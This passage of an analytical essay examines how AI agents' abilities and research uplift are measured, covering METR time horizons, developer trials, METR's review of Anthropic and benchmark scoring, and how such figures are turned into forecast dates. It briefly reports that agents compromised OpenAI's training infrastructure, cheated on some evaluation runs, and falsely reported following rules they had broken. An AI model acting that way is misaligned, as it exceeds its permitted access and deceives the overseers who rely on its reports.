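The success rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. Suppose that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the success rates then gives these horizons:

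| Implied horizon on delegated work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are extrapolated from tasks that take much longer, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure of about 12 minutes.

The growth rates are more surprising. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the 131-day doubling time METR found for models released since 2023, but the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. By this rough calculation, the slow growth is mostly in reliability. Agents finish many more long tasks than they did in March but still fail at a fair number of short ones.

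### Why the gap is so large

Naam's article lists three objections: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks might be impossible.

Impossible tasks could make an agent's 80% horizon much shorter in real research than on a benchmark. METR removes broken tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't in the code, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a *β* of 0.8, close to GPT-5's in the earlier example, has an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to seven and a half minutes. Its 50% horizon falls less, to about two and a half hours. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

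If 15% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of almost six, while the 50% horizon would stay mostly the same. An 80% threshold is therefore particularly sensitive to impossible tasks. The 15% figure is invented, and nobody has published the real share.

Another likely cause is a difference in whose time is measured. METR's times come from people new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, the same task will look much shorter in OpenAI's data. METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same repairs. Combined with the sixfold effect of impossible tasks, a difference that large would produce a gap of roughly 30-fold to 100-fold, so Naam's 33-fold gap could exist even if both sets of measurements were accurate.

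OpenAI also counts only unaided successes. A researcher watching an agent may step in because they changed their mind, or because helping is faster than waiting. The agent might have finished the task alone, as METR's tests require.

The use of ECI scores probably explains less of the gap. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon directly, at 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures. METR's 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which would put Sol's 80% horizon at two to three hours. That is still nine to 14 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes, so a better conversion from the ECI would narrow the gap but not close it.

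OpenAI's and Google's internal time horizons are fairly similar, so OpenAI's agents probably aren't unusually bad. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, but it estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A model can lead a task without finishing it unaided, so the 26% doesn't translate into a success rate or a time horizon.

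Naam is right that a manager who gives an agent with a reported eight-hour horizon eight hours of ordinary research work will usually be disappointed. But OpenAI's figures have no human baseline, so they don't show that the agent is 33 times worse than METR thinks. Researchers given the same brief requests, with no chance to ask for clarification, would also fail at some of them. If a good researcher succeeded only 85% of the time under those conditions, an 80% success rate would be close to human performance.

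### How success rates relate to uplift

An agent that often fails can still save a lot of time. Suppose an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, and a researcher needs 15 minutes to describe each task and check the result. If the researcher does the failed tasks by hand, the average task takes 1.9 hours instead of three, which makes the researcher about 1.6 times as fast. If describing and checking take an hour, the figure drops to about 1.15. Success rates alone therefore can't show how much an agent helps. Measuring that requires a comparison with people who don't have the same AI.

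In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had helped them, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points. The tools they used are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up developers now, but it remains the best reason to distrust people's own impressions of the speedup.

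In August 2025, METR began a follow-up study in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result clearly differs from zero, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

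METR considers even these numbers unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, and another finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

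A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI halves the total from 80 hours to 40, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Tasks were also hard to time when several agents worked at once. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, then couldn't say how long the original task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in its raw results, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how much larger.

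### Asking people what AI is worth

Surveys don't require persuading people to work without AI, but they depend on the impressions that the 2025 trial discredited. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, using three versions of the question, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

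METR prefers the questions about value because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a large speed-up, but the dashboard adds little value if the project didn't need it.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its questions. It found public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

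For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents would have to make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive to make up for losing 40% of the staff. That figure is within the range of METR's survey. But these trades were hypothetical, and METR regards hypothetical trades in its own survey as weak evidence. METR suggests making such questions more realistic by taking away some respondents' AI access for a month.

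### Comparing a new model with an old one

A trial can compare two AI models so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reports a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up.

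Because METR chose the task, nobody could hold back the jobs where AI would help most. Counting active human time also reduces confusion about what to record while an agent is running. The design looks much more workable than those of the earlier trials, but this pilot tested it on a single task.

The 1.8 is the gain from replacing one capable model with another, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. It measures how fast people worked, not how good their scripts were. Improvements to a script tend to get harder to find. People using the older model might cut the running time to 100 seconds in five hours and then need three more hours to reach 95. A model that got people to 95 seconds in 4.4 hours would make them 1.8 times as fast, even if the final scripts' running times differed by only a few seconds.

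Speeding up a fine-tuning script, which is one of the RE-Bench tasks, is also among the tasks that suit agents best. The pilot is good evidence that rising scores on such tests come with real time savings for people doing similar work. The newer model might be much less helpful to a researcher deciding which of three projects to abandon.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's overall progress depends on all its research, including the parts that are hard to delegate or test. METR was at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether AI was speeding up that progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to conduct about 15 interviews and examine internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from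 Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI).

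The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The data include models that Anthropic used internally but had not released.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
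| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

AP (2026) reported the finding more simply, saying that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The qualification "well-specified tasks" is important because METR used benchmarks to measure the speed of research, so the finding shares their main weakness. Anthropic could be improving its models' coding and mathematics twice as fast while their research judgement improves no faster than before. Even so, the acceleration is important outside evidence. If agents were good at research-engineering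 tests but useless in a laboratory, there would be no reason for the laboratory to start producing better models faster.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without the additional AI help, and that help would multiply this rate by about 1.7. The 1.7 is relative to 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some AI help. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

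One of those factors may be the kind of training Anthropic was doing. The blogger nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of posts, after METR published its assessment. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024, but they sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same training methods later.

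This objection is strong because it explains the size of the change without AI speeding up research. If Anthropic is catching up on a training method, its progress should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If better models are speeding up the research that produces the next ones, the rate should keep rising. There are too few models since October 2025 to tell which explanation is right.

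Another possibility is that a single large model, Claude Mythos, accounts for much of the apparent acceleration. A one-time jump at Mythos, with no change in the growth rate, could explain the scores of released models, but Mowshowitz thinks the scores of internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos also fits the data well if growth afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, growth did accelerate, but by less than METR's main estimate.

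OpenAI's records might also count against METR's conclusion. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so a large gain from AI at one company should appear at the other. In OpenAI's November report, use of coding agents and code per person have both risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off.

However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. Agents could help researchers run better experiments instead of more of them, and a fixed supply of GPUs limits how many anyone can run. OpenAI also shut down part of its training infrastructure in July after agents compromised it, then restored it with tighter restrictions, which may have slowed experiments for a while. Kwa thinks Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output plausibly means its researchers are more than twice as productive,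 though this is a personal view that some METR colleagues dispute. Grendel1209's argument is a good reason not to infer an eightfold gain in productivity from that increase, but it doesn't rule out a twofold gain.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it lists important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

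Readers can examine the trend in Anthropic's index but have much less evidence about what caused it. To check METR's 80% estimate, an outsider would want to know how quickly Anthropic's computing power had grown in each area of research, which improvements had mattered most, and how much agents had contributed to them. METR had access to measures of training and computing power, as well as Anthropic's analyses of AI speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR reports no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR looked for the right ones.

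The redacted evidence may not be decisive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions are a bigger problem for the claim about how much AI contributed to the acceleration than for the acceleration itself, which is visible in scores METR published.

The public version of an earlier Anthropic report, released in August, gave a more definite impression than the private version. It described the speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading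 indicators in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, after reading the private version of the report, that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

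## What does a low score rule out?

A drop-in remote worker has to be able to finish commissioned work. In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of the index's freelance projects, so nobody could have hired it as a drop-in remote worker. The best agent now fails 59%, so it still lacks an ability the milestone requires, and the milestone hasn't been reached. This inference holds even if the test covers only part of a job, which makes it safer than any inference from a high score.

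Allwork.Space (2026) argues that the index leaves out client interaction, project management and teamwork, so AI's failure on the better-defined work that remains makes the case against replacement even stronger. That follows only if the missing work is harder for AI than the work in the index. Some of it probably is, but an agent that can't model an engagement ring may still be able to keep a project on schedule. The index also leaves out content writing, which AI could already do.

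The index also averages over 23 kinds of work, and no human freelancer could do them all. A good animator would fail most of the architecture projects and still find clients. Suppose the fields were equally large, and an agent completed 90% of the projects in a sixth of them and none in the rest. It would score 15%, but clients in those fields could sensibly hire it. A low average therefore rules out a general remote worker but not an agent that can do one kind of job.

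### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

The index gives each project a single pass-or-fail score. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes the drawback of such scoring: an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks gets the same zero as an agent that completes one.

If a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability *p*, it meets all ten with probability *p*^10. At 80% per requirement, the agent completes about 11% of projects, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Halving the error rate from 20% to 10%, or from 10% to 5%, therefore raises the completion rate by roughly 25 percentage points.

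Near the bottom of the scale, large improvements barely change the score. When an agent goes from meeting 50% of the requirements to meeting 70%, its score rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%, which on 240 projects is about seven passes instead of none. So an agent with a low score can still have substantial ability, and its score can rise quickly once most of its work is nearly right.

Real requirements aren't independent, though. An agent that can't build a 3D model of a bathroom will fail every requirement that depends on the model. A wrong measurement in a floor plan causes errors in all the furniture layouts that use it. Qualities that sound separate also tend to be correlated. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses five grading criteria and finds that they probably measure only two or three underlying qualities.

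When failures cluster like this, an agent with the same average score gets more projects entirely right. If all ten requirements always passed or failed together, an agent that met 80% of them on average would complete 80% of projects instead of 11%. Trade-offs between requirements have the opposite effect, for example when an agent spends its whole budget on attractive pictures and neglects the measurements. At the extreme, an agent could meet each of ten requirements 90% of the time and never complete a project, because a different requirement failed each time.

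Clustering seems to be the much stronger effect in coding. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks with a median of ten weighted criteria each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and full credit on 26.6% of its runs. If success on each of ten criteria were independent, it would have earned full credit on only about 2% of runs. For all seven models, the full-credit rate is about what three or four independent requirements would produce. This comparison is rough because the criteria have different weights and some failures cap the whole score.

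| Share of requirements met | Projects completed, ten independent requirements | Projects completed, three independent requirements | Projects completed, all pass or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 13% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% | 51% | 80% |
| 90% | 35% | 73% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 86% | 95% |

Clustering also means that an agent with a low score is less capable than the simple formula suggests. A score of 2.5% would mean that the agent met 69% of the requirements if there were ten independent ones, but 29% if there were three. The lower figure better fits the empty files and eight-second videos of 2025. Freelance projects don't come with such a list of requirements, so neither figure is a measurement, but the range is too wide to assume that the failed work was nearly finished.

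The only way to tell whether a low score understates an agent's ability is to look at its failures. On the phone tasks in *iOSWorld* (2026), the strongest agents met most of the criteria even when they failed the task, so the pass rate understated their ability.

### When a near miss is still a failure

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in simulated companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Tasks had about 13 requirements on average, and an agent had to meet all of them to pass. The best configuration, using Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of its attempts. Allowing one missed requirement per task roughly doubled the top configurations' scores.

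That is close to what independent mistakes would produce. An agent that meets each of 13 requirements 92.5% of the time would meet all 13 on 36% of attempts and miss at most one on about 75%. These agents often failed because of a single mistake.

But 28% of the requirements forbid something. In one task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a university calendar that already has 283 events, and the finished calendar must have exactly 286. An agent that books all three interviews but deletes someone else's meeting meets most of the requirements, but its employer would still be unhappy with the work. Panavas and colleagues argue that a workflow with one violated control has failed. That rule is right for work like theirs, but it would be too harsh for a draft report missing a paragraph that an editor could add in five minutes.

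The choice of pass mark can affect a score more than the choice of model. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, 53.86% of runs pass with a mark of 75%, 31.72% with a mark of 85%, and 7.38% with a mark of 95%. The agents' work is identical in all three cases. The same experiment could therefore lead to a headline that AI fails 93% of such tasks or one that it completes more than half of them.

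### Four causes of a low score

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability, has an inadequate scaffold or budget, lacks information or software that the work requires, or faces a faulty task or grader. Only a lack of ability is direct evidence that a milestone has not been reached. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published findings, has unusual results because they separate several of these causes for a single model.

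According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programmers. The score rose to 95% after the researchers checked the failures by hand, accepted eight answers that the grader had rejected and removed a task that had become impossible. The scaffold accounted for 36 of the 58 points originally missing, and faulty tasks and grading accounted for 17, which leaves five for missing ability.

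**A weak scaffold or small budget** is part of the reason for a low score if changing only the scaffold or budget raises it. Trying one other scaffold isn't enough to rule out a weak scaffold, because the best one depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored almost ten points higher with the old CORE-Bench scaffold than with Claude Code. A larger budget can also raise the score. On *EverydayBench*, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 45.45% at its highest.

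**A faulty task or grader** becomes apparent when an expert finds that a rejected answer is right. CORE-Bench's grader penalised tiny rounding differences and valid interpretations of vague questions. These faults were very hard to notice while the best agents scored around 20%. Stronger agents solve more tasks in ways that the test-makers didn't expect, so a strict grader wrongly rejects more of their answers.

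Such faults are common even in well-known benchmarks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that OpenAI had already found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited in the older SWE-bench Verified. If the tests for 30% of tasks rejected every answer, an agent that solved 90% of the rest would score 63%. But faulty tests can also accept incomplete work, so fixing them doesn't always raise the score.

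Vrdoljak and colleagues guard against this by requiring each task author's own solution to score 100% and the unchanged code to score zero. On their hardest task, which involves a compiler, all seven models still scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The author's solution proves that the task is possible, but the grader might still reject other good solutions, and someone would have to read the models' attempts to rule that out.

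**Missing context or software** explains a failure that disappears once someone supplies the missing file or program. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, thought the first tests on the Remote Labor Index probably understated what the models could do. Agents had an hour and little of the relevant software. The desktop ran Linux, so they couldn't use Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. A human freelancer would also have failed many of the projects under those conditions.

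The index's team then extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Opus 4.5, which still completed only 3.75% of the projects. The poor conditions therefore explain little of the 97.5% failure rate. Faulty grading also explains little of it, since the team's own check found no work that graders had wrongly rejected.

Missing context is also a weaker excuse for a remote worker than for a chatbot, because finding available context is part of a remote worker's job. No new hire could follow an organisation's preferred chart style on the first day if it existed only in a designer's head, but they could be expected to find it in a shared folder of old charts. In the tasks that Hong and colleagues set, the agents could have found the context, so failures to find it do count against them.

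If a fault persists after an agent has had more time, better tools and a chance to review its work, the remaining explanation is **missing ability**. Agents on the freelance index had all three by July 2026. One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still found it unprofessional because the prongs were crude.

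An agent may also have an ability that it can't use reliably. In the ExpertCrowd tests, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 of the 100 tasks, but it did so all five times on only nine. It would be a poor choice for unsupervised work on most of the others. A programmer who could recognise a good attempt would get far more useful work from it than you would expect from its score of 26.6%.

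Finally, a low score may reflect tasks chosen to be hard. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their final 100 tasks to be difficult for current models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned full credit on 3% of its runs on those tasks, but scored about 72% on DeepSWE, another benchmark of original programming tasks. Neither score measures the share of ordinary programming that the model can do.

### Why one milestone could arrive first

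Opus 4.5 scored 95% on CORE-Bench, according to corrected results from the benchmark's developers, but Scale Labs lists it at 3.75% on the Remote Labor Index. The CORE-Bench score doesn't show that Opus 4.5 can do research, because reproducing a paper is a much narrower job. The low Remote Labor Index score is very weak evidence that it can't, because the index leans toward multimedia work, such as animating a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company, which AI researchers don't need to do.

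The kind of failure matters more than the test it comes from. Making ugly 3D models is a problem for a general remote worker but almost irrelevant for an AI researcher. Failing to check its own work, as the agent that delivered the eight-second video did, would be a serious problem in either job. Panavas and colleagues also saw agents perform a required check and then act against the result, or report that they had followed rules they had broken. In a laboratory, other people would base their work on those false reports.

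Poor research judgement has the opposite pattern. The AI-written papers in the shadow evaluations were clear rejections, which counts heavily against an automated AI researcher but very little against an agent that reconciles invoices or edits podcasts.

"Any remote job" literally includes AI research, so a system that fails at research can't be a fully general remote worker. But the AI Futures Project's version of the milestone covers only 95% of remote jobs. AI researchers are a tiny share of the workforce, so a system could meet that standard without being able to replace them. Under that definition, either remote-worker automation or AI-researcher automation could come first.

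AI researchers might be automated before remote workers because AI research requires a narrower set of skills, and agents are already very good at the programming involved. The order might also be reversed, since most jobs don't involve deciding which uncertain idea deserves a month of experiments. Recent results don't show which will happen first, because even the best agents fail most freelance projects, and in August agents were still failing at open-ended research.

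The gap between automated remote workers and automated researchers could last longer if remote workers came first. They would bring in money for AI companies but wouldn't directly supply the missing research judgement. If automated researchers came first, they could work on the remaining weaknesses in 3D design or video, as Aschenbrenner expected.

### Two readings of the first result

When the Remote Labor Index appeared, many readers took the 2.5% score as evidence against near-term automation. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* offered the score as an answer to anyone who claimed that AI would replace all remote workers within five years, although it also noted that newer models were improving. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* called the result a "sharp reality check". Accounting Times concluded that agents completing whole projects alone was "not a short-term outcome".

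Others treated 2.5% as a starting level. *What the 2.5% Success Rate on the Remote Labor Index Means* (2026) recommended the index as the benchmark to watch that year. Mazeika and colleagues already had some evidence for this view, since newer models generally ranked above older ones in their Elo ratings even though almost all the work failed.

The sceptics were right that no agent in October 2025 could have replaced a competent freelancer across the index. But the 2.5% score didn't justify their conclusions about later years, because a single score doesn't show how fast performance will change. Thirteen months later, the best agent completed 41.3% of the projects. That is still well short of replacing all remote workers, and UNU's five years aren't over, but the 2.5% score is no longer a reason to doubt the forecast.

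Allwork.Space made a better argument in April 2026, when it called talk of broad replacement premature. Besides the low scores, it cited the Budget Lab at Yale, which had found no sign of AI affecting economy-wide employment. Higher benchmark scores don't refute that finding, because AI can complete test projects without eliminating jobs.

People who saw the low score as a starting level were closer to right, but almost any later score would have fit their view, since they gave no date by which it had to rise. At first they had little evidence. By February 2026 the best score was 4.2%, which was only four more completed projects than at launch. If each project had ten independent requirements, that would correspond to meeting 73% of them instead of 69%, a gain that all-or-nothing scoring nearly hides. By July, the best agent was completing about one project in six.

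## What do rising scores imply, and how are they turned into dates?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in mid-2028, but that date has very little value as a forecast because two-thirds of the rise came after July and scores usually flatten once only the hardest projects remain. Forecasters mostly use METR's time horizons instead, because horizons have no upper limit and have grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

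### From a doubling time to a date

If a horizon doubles at a constant rate, the time it needs to reach a target is

doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A naive extrapolation by Kinniment and colleagues reaches a time horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Going from 40 hours, or one working week, to 200 takes log₂(200/40) ≈ 2.3 doublings, which is about eight months at their central doubling time of 3.6 months. This implies a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026.

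| Doubling time | Time from 40 hours to 200 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (fast end of METR's interval) | 4.9 months | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months (central estimate) | 8.4 months | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months (slow end) | 11.4 months | October 2027 |

The doubling time matters more for distant targets. For a 2,000-hour task (roughly a working year), the same interval gives a range of 12 to 28 months.

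An error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount. ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold error possible. That equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by a little over four months at the central rate.

A 200-hour horizon isn't one of the two milestones, so estimating a date for an automated coder or researcher needs further assumptions about what horizon is required, how horizons will grow, and how benchmark tasks relate to real work.

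### What a milestone date assumes

Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% adds seven to nine months at METR's latest rate, because 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

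The required horizon might be only a few weeks. Cotra points out that several people can usefully share a month-long software project, but not the debugging of one failing test. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might divide a project of any size among other agents. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

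The next assumption is that growth stays exponential. Growth might speed up, because an agent that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. It might also slow down, because some of the recent growth may have come from companies devoting an increasing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising for long.

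The table shows how many months it takes to reach three targets from 40 hours if the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Target horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| 250,000 hours (125 working years) | 26 | 45 | 84 |

The curves are almost indistinguishable at a horizon of 200 hours, but they reach 125 working years nearly five years apart. The fastest curve reaches an infinite horizon after 36 months. A small disagreement about the shape of the curve can therefore matter more than all the uncertainty in METR's measurements.

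The last assumption is about how benchmark horizons translate to real work. If horizons on delegated research stayed 33 times shorter than those inferred from benchmarks, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI's records, every date would be five doublings, or 18 months, later. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so a fixed delay is too optimistic. In the rough fit to OpenAI's success rates, the 80% horizon rose by less than half a doubling between March and October. At that pace, a horizon of one working year would be about two decades away. The fit is too crude to use as a forecast, but it shows how much the dates depend on the choice of data.

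### How the AI Futures Project combines the assumptions

The AI Futures Project's model is based on effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the original version, the forecaster chose a required time horizon and estimated how quickly horizons were growing. These inputs determined how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The model then simulated how soon a leading company would reach that amount, taking into account that AI could speed up the research.

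One parameter set how much harder each doubling of the horizon was than the last. Changing it could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050. Assuming a constant doubling time gave 2035 when the other parameters were kept at one team member's values. METR's data can't be used to choose the right value because several growth curves fit them equally well, as Moss found.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that this method has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate the uplift AI gives a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so a simple version of their method assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

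In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The other rows below change one of these inputs at a time.

| Assumption | Arrival of the automated coder |
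|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |

The last two rows use the results of METR's second trial with developers, which METR thinks understate how much AI helps. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The 3.6-month doubling time is based on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. On its own, that rise implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to 3.6 months because Claude Mythos Preview was more capable than expected from Anthropic's long-term trend. They think the staff probably exaggerate their uplift, but this would substantially distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had been growing.

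The full model also allows for a revenue trend, and each author decides how much weight to give the three methods. In August, their median dates for the arrival of an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All three forecasters used the same model, so the differences come from their judgements about its inputs and what it leaves out.

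### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such a system would be a drop-in remote worker as well.

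The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI is speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of getting a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
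| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson in which better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

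The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic or estimates by its staff. The last method also relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model in August, because it keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate. Keeping only the runs that also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

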